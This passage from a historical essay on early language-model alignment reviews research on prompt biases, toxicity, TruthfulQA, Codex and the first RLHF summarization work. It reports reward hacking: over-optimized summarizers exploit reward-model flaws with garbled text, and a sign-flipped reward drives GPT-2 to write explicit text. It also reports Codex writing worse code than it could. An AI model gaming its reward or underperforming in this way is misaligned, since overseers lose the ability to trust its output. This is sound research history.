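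Changing the examples or layout in the prompt also changed the results a lot. Adding more examples didn't reliably help, and accuracy still varied widely with 16. When the model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, giving it one example instead of none lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because it often repeated that example's label.

Zhao and colleagues traced the trouble to three biases:

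- The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt. On a test of factual knowledge, half its answers repeated an answer from one of the examples, when only a quarter should have.
- It favored labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative review, it labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favored words that are common on the web. In the encyclopedia task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally frequent.

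All three make sense for a model trained to predict web pages. Text repeats itself, recent words are a good guide to the next one, and common words are more likely to come next than rare ones. These patterns are useful for continuing a document, but misleading when a user wants each review judged on its merits.

Zhao and colleagues showed that the model often had the information it needed, because they could correct its answers without retraining it. They replaced the review with "N/A", for which an unbiased model should give "positive" a 50% probability. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They then divided the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A" and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, a review that the model had rated 65% positive would get 0.65/0.618 for "positive" and 0.35/0.382 for "negative", or about 53% positive after rescaling. The correction raised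 average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using a larger model did not reliably fix the problem, since accuracy could still vary widely between prompts at 175 billion parameters.

### Toxic continuations

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the WebText replica, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, and counted those that scored at least 0.5 as toxic.

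In 25 attempts at continuing a harmless opening, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of writing something toxic at least once, and GPT-2 had a 48% chance. After toxic openings, the chances were 87% for GPT-3 and 88% for GPT-2. The rate per continuation was lower. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic, which is still too many for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, warns that even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 could be a serious problem in many applications.

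The scoring tool was biased against text by or about minorities, as toxicity classifiers usually are, and on a sample of GPT-2's output the tool's scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the researchers' judgments. The individual figures are therefore rough, but the comparison between models probably holds.

To find the source of the toxicity, Gehman and colleagues examined the training data. They obtained WebText from OpenAI and compared it with the replica, using Perspective API to rate the documents in both. It rated 4.3% of WebText's documents as toxic and 2.1% of the replica's, even though OpenAI had blocked certain Reddit communities and offensive words from WebText. At least 212,000 documents in the replica, or about 3%, came from links shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. GPT-2 trained on at least 40,000 pages shared in r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared in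 r/WhiteRights. All of those pages had met the 3-karma rule, which shows that votes were a weak filter.

The best evidence that training data matters comes from an experiment on GPT-2. After further pretraining on nontoxic documents, its chance of continuing a harmless opening with toxic text fell from 48% to 23%, and further pretraining on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Model size appears to have mattered little. The main comparison used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and the two models did about equally badly.

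CTRL is a single model trained on many kinds of text, and it takes a marker for the kind to write. When set to write like Wikipedia, it had a 44% chance of toxicity after harmless openings. Because CTRL was also trained on other text, this result doesn't show what a model trained only on clean text would do. Gehman and colleagues describe the model as trained only on Wikipedia, and took the result as a sign that the prompt can outweigh clean training data.

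The training objective also contributes to toxic output, because a model that predicts text well has to match the tone of what came before. *GLaM* found that the toxicity of its model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. Cleaner data can make abuse rarer, but a model that predicts well and has seen any abuse in training will still tend to continue an abusive prompt with more abuse. InstructGPT later produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful.

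### Common falsehoods

GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. A larger model or more training might fix such an error, because the right answer is also the best prediction. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied a different kind of mistake, where the false answer is the better prediction because people often write it. They called these mistakes imitative falsehoods and expected larger models to produce more of them.

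TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless. The second largest model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

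The largest GPT-3 model, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, did best and was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. In an open-source family of similar models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Three features of the test make these numbers harder to interpret. First, Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could do well by saying nothing useful. The largest GPT-3 gave answers both true and informative only 21% of the time, against 87% for the human participant. Second, the human score came from that one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access. Third, Lin and colleagues had tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage against smaller ones.

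They ran several checks on whether the trend was real. It also appeared in the open-source family, which had played no part in choosing the questions, and in a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score by being evasive. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference. These results make it likely that the larger models really were better at reproducing popular misconceptions, at least on questions chosen to bring them out.

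The objective is more clearly at fault here than it was for toxicity. If most people who write about broken mirrors mention bad luck, a perfect predictor of their writing will mention it too. Better data would help, but votes were a poor way to get it. False stories can be popular, and GPT-3's filter scored unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with a different objective was more promising than making models larger. By the time of the paper's final version, other groups had tested newer models, which did better but still scored far below humans. One of them, InstructGPT, gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

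### Bugs in the prompt's code

Codex was an OpenAI model for writing computer programs, trained on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote more bugs when the code in its prompt already had some. The bugs in the prompts were subtle, such as a loop that runs one time too many, so the code would often run without errors but give a wrong answer.

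The Codex researchers argued that this showed misalignment, meaning that a model doesn't do what the user wants even though it can. Codex wrote fewer bugs after good code, so it was capable of better work. The researchers also told it to write correct code, and assumed that they could easily fine-tune it to detect such an instruction. If so, Codex could detect when a user didn't want bugs, yet it still wrote more of them after buggy code.

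The buggy prompts may simply have confused Codex because they were unlike its training data. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub has plenty of bad code and they had chosen common kinds of mistake. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test whether the mistakes they chose were common.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) supports a more complicated explanation. It tested four other models on unfinished programs. When the unfinished code was sound, the models completed it correctly 41% to 55% of the time. When it contained a potential bug that a good programmer could work around, they succeeded only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time. They did better, at 3.9% to 9.3%, when given no unfinished code. A much larger model, with 16 billion parameters, had similar trouble.

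The paper suggests that the models either overlooked small changes in the code and wrote the usual ending, or failed to work around the bug because high-quality code rarely contains examples of doing so. Neither explanation requires a model to imitate a bad programmer. If the second is right, a developer could fill that gap in the training data with examples of people repairing faulty code.

### A misaligned objective or a badly written prompt

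By 2021 many researchers described faults like these as alignment problems. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who was by then at DeepMind, wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). The paper discusses what can go wrong when designers accidentally train a language system to do something other than what they want. Ouyang and colleagues cite it for its catalog of the resulting behavior, which includes producing harmful content and exploiting flaws in a badly specified objective. They called GPT-3's language modeling objective itself misaligned.

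OpenAI had already raised some of these doubts when it introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote that the pretraining objective gives every token equal weight, important or not, and that a useful assistant may be better thought of as acting toward a goal than as making predictions. They expected scaling up prediction alone to eventually reach its limits. Their suggested remedies included learning the objective from people (citing Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work) and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

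Blaming the training objective is slightly misleading, though, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss and does teach models to respond to requests. The diagnosis is most convincing as a claim about predicting ordinary web pages, whose writers mostly weren't answering anyone and were sometimes wrong or abusive. It therefore supports training on better-chosen text as well as on human comparisons of model outputs, and doesn't by itself favor reinforcement learning.

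In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that solved examples often point GPT-3 to a task it has already learned, and that a well-written prompt with no examples can do better than one with several. If so, poor results may be due more to the prompt than to the model. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from its prompt, since they thought it must have learned translation during pretraining but might be learning tasks with made-up words from the prompt itself.

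There was good evidence that GPT-3 could do more than its usual outputs showed. Its gains on LAMBADA came from a change of format, and Zhao and colleagues got much better answers from the same model by correcting for its biases. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one, but on other attempts it answered about half the time.

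All of this is consistent with the diagnosis of misalignment, because the Codex researchers call a model misaligned only if it has an ability that it fails to use for the person asking. The disagreement was over how to fix the problem, particularly whether users should learn to write better prompts or developers should change the model.

Better prompts were only a partial remedy. Even with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 51% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would get 50%. On TruthfulQA, changing the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-3 avoided false statements, but didn't significantly affect how often its answers were both true and informative. Prompting also left the work to the user. The person who had clearly asked for a story about a frog would have had to learn how GPT-3 continues documents to get one.

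## The first language models trained on human comparisons, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI's safety researchers tried using human comparisons to change the model, instead of leaving users to write better prompts. They started with GPT-2 in 2019. The model learned a new writing style quickly, but when they trained it to summarize, it mostly copied sentences from the source text. In 2020 they worked much more closely with their labelers and produced a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. Both projects trained models for single tasks rather than as general assistants.

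### Happier stories from 5,000 comparisons

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half as many as the largest. OpenAI had pretrained the model on WebText, and the researchers trained it further on books. In the simplest tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a particular style. Labelers hired through Scale AI read the passage with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the happiest or, in a separate version of the task, the most vividly descriptive. Offering four continuations instead of two made better use of the time a labeler spent reading the passage.

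The reward model used an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(labeler picks A) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(rC) + exp(rD))

If A scores 1 and the other three score 0, the reward model predicts that a labeler will pick A about 48% of the time, compared with 25% if all four scores are equal.

Ziegler and colleagues then trained GPT-2 against the reward model, with a KL penalty. Because the labelers judged only style, the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without it, a model trained to sound positive produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

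After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was happiness and 86% when it was description. Training on 20,000 comparisons did not clearly improve the results. The new model also beat, in 77% of cases, a model trained to score well with a program that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with someone asking, "Hello, can I help you?" In one of the new model's continuations, the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

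One accident showed how closely a model can follow its reward. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate as low as possible. The researchers had instructed labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

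### Summarizers that copied

Summarizing took many more comparisons, up to 60,000 for each kind of text. Ziegler and colleagues used the same CNN and Daily Mail articles as Paulus and colleagues, along with Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The main model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without imitating any human summaries. Labelers compared its summaries with several alternatives:

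| Alternative | Preferred the feedback model (Reddit) | Preferred the feedback model (news) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human summaries, then on feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

These figures are noisy. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons lost to one trained on half as many. It is still suspicious that a model's summaries would beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lose to the opening sentences of the post. Ziegler and colleagues found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

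The summarization model reused the first three words of a Reddit post in 28% of its summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler word such as "hey" or "so". GPT-2 also skipped such openings before it was trained on human feedback, so the model may not have learned this from the feedback.

### Why labelers rewarded copying

The researchers told labelers to look for summaries that stated the important points accurately, and to mark down any information that wasn't in the text. The instructions had no rule against copying. A copied sentence is nearly always faithful to its source, whereas GPT-2 often changed the meaning when it paraphrased, by swapping names or running sentences together. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared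 with 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on human summaries, and 6 and 6 for GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

GPT-2 already copied occasionally, so some of the summaries labelers saw were copies. In this account, labelers who followed the instructions would tend to choose them, the reward model would learn to score copying highly, and reinforcement learning would make copying more common.

However, this doesn't fully explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, because that is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate. They collected comparisons continuously while the model trained, which made such habits hard to catch. By the time they identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

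The labelers often chose differently from the researchers. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate of agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix gives 38% and reports 46% as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. By either figure, the reward model was trained on judgments that the researchers only partly shared. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that having the same labelers evaluate the finished model could not reveal this mismatch.

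They had tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model changed, much as Christiano had expected.

### Closer work with the labelers

Several of the same researchers tried again with larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They started from a public dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. They kept only posts from communities that a general reader could follow, removed posts on topics such as graphic sex and suicide, and required summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

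Reddit played a different role here than in WebText. Its users wrote the posts to be summarized, and their own summaries served as free demonstrations. The preferences all came from hired labelers rather than Reddit votes. The labelers made 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with these labelers:

- They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the quality of the work.
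- They paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra for rushing.
- New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers.
- Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they already knew the story.

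On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the far lower ones from 2019, because guessing between two summaries gives 50% agreement. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for only one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs.

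### Better summaries than people had written

The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3. Each was fine-tuned on the Reddit users' summaries and then trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the users' summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better than the smaller one, and labelers gave its summaries the highest possible score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the users' summaries.

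This time the model didn't just copy from the post. About 46% of the two-word sequences in the larger feedback model's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, slightly less than the 49% for a supervised model of the same size.

It wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To estimate how much that mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's predicted win rate against the users' summaries was roughly 65%, about 5 percentage points lower than before the adjustment. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

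A bigger weakness is that the supervised models used for comparison had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, often carelessly, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work. In a fair test, labelers would have spent the same hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive, so their results show that training on comparisons improved on free summaries of uneven quality, but not whether it would improve on carefully written ones. The feedback method also took a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for most of a year.

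### News articles and the low standard of the references

Stiennon and colleagues also tried the Reddit-trained models on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models below have 6.7 billion parameters:

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback model trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
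| Supervised model trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This suggests it had learned something about summarizing in general from the comparisons. But the human references were a weak benchmark, since the article's first three sentences easily beat them.

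To investigate this odd result, the researchers looked at 143 comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written it for people who had already seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

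That partly justifies the 2019 labelers' choices, at least for news, where copied sentences often do make a better summary than the official one. Their choices on Reddit posts are harder to defend, because they preferred the first three sentences to the author's own summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copying scored poorly on Reddit posts in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many bad summaries by then, which may explain some of the change.

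### Optimizing the reward model too far

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. They then asked labelers to compare these models' summaries with the users' summaries.

A little training improved the summaries. As training continued, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The researchers needed new human judgments to find where quality began to fall, because the scores alone would not have revealed it.

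The most heavily trained model still recognizably summarized the posts, but in bizarre language. One Reddit user asked what to do about a broken fridge that the landlord wouldn't repair. The model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. It used nearly the same formula for a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The model's KL divergence from the supervised model was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

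The researchers measured some of the reward models' errors. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. On posts from a community where people share embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher after the researchers added a needless "What should I do?" to the end. A similar error in the earlier reward model could explain the pleas for help, although the researchers didn't test this.

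Optimizing too hard for a metric that isn't learned, such as ROUGE, also made summaries worse. When Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the best ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries selected with the reward model to be about as good as those from reinforcement learning. Selection required no further training of the language model, but the model had to generate many summaries for each one used.

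### Three arguments against imitation

Supervised fine-tuning makes the human-written text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximizing its likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why this might not produce the best text. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

**The loss doesn't measure how serious an error is.** Yang's Avatar example showed this for a choice of genre, and the same holds for facts. Suppose a demonstration reads "My landlord refused to fix the fridge." Models A and B both give "refused" a probability of 0.5, but model A gives 0.4 to "declined" and model B gives 0.4 to "agreed". Both have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on that word, yet model B will produce a falsehood 40% of the time.

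More data would separate the models, because other people describing similar disputes will sometimes write "declined", and model B will have a higher loss when they do. But that loss penalizes model B for failing to predict a synonym and doesn't account for the harm done by a false statement. The argument is therefore strongest for imperfect models, since a perfect model of truthful writers would seldom write "agreed" here.

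Stiennon and colleagues' data support the general point. When labelers compared two summaries by the larger feedback model, the one that a supervised model considered more probable won no more than half the time. The larger reward model predicted their choices 62% of the time. (Part of the difference is due to length, because longer texts are less probable and labelers tended to like them.)

A model trained to imitate human summaries also learns to imitate the bad ones. If 30% of the summaries it learns from are poor, a perfect imitator will write poor summaries 30% of the time. It will also win exactly half its comparisons with the human summaries, because its own will be equally good on average. The model trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, more than perfect imitation could achieve.

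Developers can reduce the problem without comparisons by removing poor examples or by having the model always choose its most likely next word. Stiennon and colleagues did both. Choosing the most likely word helps if good writers tend to choose the same words. But suppose good summaries of a post begin in seven different ways, each with a probability of 10%, and the bad ones all begin with the same phrase, which has a probability of 30%. The model would then choose the bad opening. Comparisons avoid this because labelers can mark that opening as worse, however common it is.

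**Errors compound as the model writes.** Ranzato and colleagues described this problem, called exposure bias, in 2015. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of tokens until its first mistake and 5% after it. On average, it will make about 0.9 mistakes in a 48-token summary, compared with 0.5 if the rate had stayed at 1%, and about 21 in a 500-token answer, compared with 5.

So compounding matters much more for long texts, where Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to be particularly useful. Compounding explains their own results less convincingly, because their summaries were so short. Their experiments measured the combined benefit of training on feedback, so they can't show how much each of the three problems contributed.

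### Whether models grew for the sake of human feedback

Dario Amodei, a co-author of both papers, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, he called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up" and explained that earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

Two other founders, probably Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, gave further reasons in the same exchange. Their names are inferred from context because an automatic transcript of Anthropic's recording labels speakers only by letter, and sometimes wrongly. Kaplan, speaking just before Amodei, recalled a worry that powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. Language models were appealing because they would have to learn a lot of implicit human knowledge. Olah added that Amodei's safety team did the scaling work partly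 to forecast AI progress, which it hoped would make others take the team and its safety concerns seriously.

Some evidence from the time supports Amodei's account. The 2017 prototype with smaller language models had failed, and in 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to interact with and give feedback on. Ziegler and colleagues also presented their work as a step toward amplification and debate.

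But generative pretraining, the method behind the GPT models, had a separate origin. Ziegler and colleagues traced it to work by Dai and Le in 2015 and to Radford's first GPT model in 2018, which used pretraining to improve results on ordinary supervised language tasks. They described their project as combining those advances with learning from human preferences. The GPT-2 paper gave a different reason for using a large model, which was that it might learn many tasks from web pages without special training.

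The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that models had been too weak. A 774-million-parameter model learned a style from 5,000 comparisons. When summarizing went badly, Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data. A year later, a model trained with human feedback beat human summaries. It had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2, though OpenAI had pretrained it on a larger and more varied collection of text. Labeling and models both improved in 2020, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

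Stiennon and colleagues found that size did help. Doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1. At that rate, going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters would add between 5 and 6 points. That gain is useful, but it doesn't suggest that human feedback stops working below a certain size, and neither project required a model as large as GPT-3. Amodei's account is believable as the reason his own team wanted larger models, but it leaves out other reasons OpenAI built them, including those his co-founders gave.

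## Fixes that used no preference data, 2020 to 2021

By the end of 2020, human comparisons had improved language models at single tasks such as summarizing Reddit posts, but this took thousands of hours of labeling and a lot of computing. Developers could instead write a long prompt, remove bad text before pretraining, or fine-tune a model on good answers, all of which were cheaper. In 2021, several groups measured how much each of these methods helped.

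### A prompt made of sample conversations

Anthropic started with a prompt, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used as a baseline for more complicated ways to make a general assistant helpful, honest and harmless. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an AI assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's request came at the end, as the start of another conversation, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before they had any tests to tune it on.

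"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tested a prompt made of 14 example conversations on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One test contained about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse response, and measured how often a model favored the better one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it. It also improved harmlessness scores, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

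The prompt's effect on toxicity also depended on model size. Larger models wrote more toxic text on average without the prompt, but with it, toxicity seemed to fall as models grew. After toxic openings, the prompt made a big difference only in models with about 12 billion parameters or more. It also made small models write worse Python code, while the two largest wrote better code.

A later result from *UniDetox* (2025) fits this pattern. A safety prompt had only a limited effect on the toxicity of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT base model. The prompt failed to detoxify two other models of about the same size, and it made the models' text much less varied.

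Askell and colleagues also had contractors talk to pairs of models and choose the better replies, about 6,000 times in all. The contractors preferred the full prompt to a short one with a single sample conversation. The researchers left out models with no prompt because those would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation, so the comparisons don't show how much the prompt helped compared with no prompt. The contractors also saw little difference between the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues didn't think the two were equally good, and blamed the result on the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly suspected their labelers of taking shortcuts.

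### Context distillation

A long prompt takes extra compute because the model has to process it with every request. It also leaves less room for other text. Anthropic's models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt probably used about 6,000 of them.

Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations has a different effect from putting them in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, so it will continue one that appears in its prompt, but it won't predict 64 without one. In the same way, fine-tuning on the conversations teaches a model that such conversations are common, whereas the aim is for it to respond as if they were in its prompt.

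Their solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as the original model with the prompt:

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection such as the pretraining data, p₀ is the original model and p is the new model being trained. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model with the prompt gives "Sorry" a 60% chance of coming next, and the new model without the prompt gives it 20%. Counting all other words as one option, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. The loss is zero when the new model also gives 60%. RLHF uses the same measure of difference in its KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, whereas training on this loss moves the model away from its starting point.

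The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests. Contractors chose the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues considered weak evidence that distillation loses something. Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later used context distillation before reinforcement learning.

### Why Anthropic expected prompts to reach a limit

Askell and colleagues wrote that prompting might do more for alignment than they had first expected, but they still thought it would have significant limitations. A prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of the text it trained on. This is a particular problem for honesty, because an honest assistant has to be accurate about its own abilities. For example, a model that imitates a helpful travel agent from its training data may imply that it can book a flight even if it can't. Christiano had raised a similar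 objection to demonstrations, which teach a system to answer as a person would even when it should do something else.

Askell and colleagues found it "a bit ironic" that the models did best on the honesty questions but still made things up when people talked to them. The researchers also expected developers to train later models with a mixture of methods, including reinforcement learning, and doubted that prompts would work as well on those models.

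### Removing toxic text before pretraining

Filtering removes bad text from the training data. Developers commonly used a blocklist, discarding every page that contained a listed word. This missed hateful pages that avoided those words and discarded harmless pages that quoted or discussed them.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at Cohere, a company that builds language models, tried to do better by using a language model as the filter in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wrote trigger phrases, short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a typical white supremacist claim. They added each phrase after the opening of each document and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters calculate how probable the phrase was there. A racist claim is more likely to follow the opening of a racist article than that of a recipe, so they removed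 documents that made a trigger phrase probable. The final dataset was 3.7% smaller than the original.

Models trained on this filtered data wrote less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered only with a blocklist. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered models on two standard tests, including LAMBADA. One of the tests contained hate speech, so Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests rewarded toxic language. But when they removed test items containing blocklisted words, a model trained on blocklist-filtered text still did worse than an unfiltered one.

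The filter also flagged mostly harmless documents. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues read a sample of the flagged documents and judged 83% harmless and 9% harmful. They found that another 6% explained hateful views or argued against them.

### What stricter filtering cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the effects of increasingly strict filters. At DeepMind, they trained four versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl, after removing documents that Perspective API scored above a cutoff. They tested the models in the same way as Gehman and colleagues, by counting how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic:

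| Documents kept | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 87% |
| 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% | 17% | 41% |

Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, the usual threshold for toxicity, so even the mildest of these filters discarded mostly harmless text. The strictest filter raised the model's prediction loss to about that of a model a third of its size and cut its accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters, however, saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was.

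The filter did uneven damage. It raised the loss more on sentences about actresses than about male actors, more on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English.

The table also makes the remaining toxicity look worse than it was. Human raters judged most of the filtered models' highest-scoring continuations to be harmless. The word "gay", which toxicity classifiers often associate with abuse, appeared in 30% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Any further reduction in the scores might have come mainly from models avoiding such words.

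Checking the model's output was more effective. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier judged clean. This cut the figure for harmless openings from 44% to 5% without any retraining. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly improved summaries by generating many and keeping the one with the highest reward.

Detoxifying a model after pretraining had side effects too. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on GPT-2, including further training on nontoxic comments and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text, multiplied perplexity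 on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. When the prompt was in African American English, all four methods made the model more likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues traced the bias to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. People who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often mention minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. Filtering therefore relied on human judgments of online comments, which were a poor guide to what a language model should write. Even a perfect filter would only have removed bad text, and the model might still have continued a question with another question.

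### Eighty written answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, terrorism and relationships, and wrote down how the model should treat each one, guided by US law and international human rights law. For the subject of human characteristics, for example, they wrote that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty.

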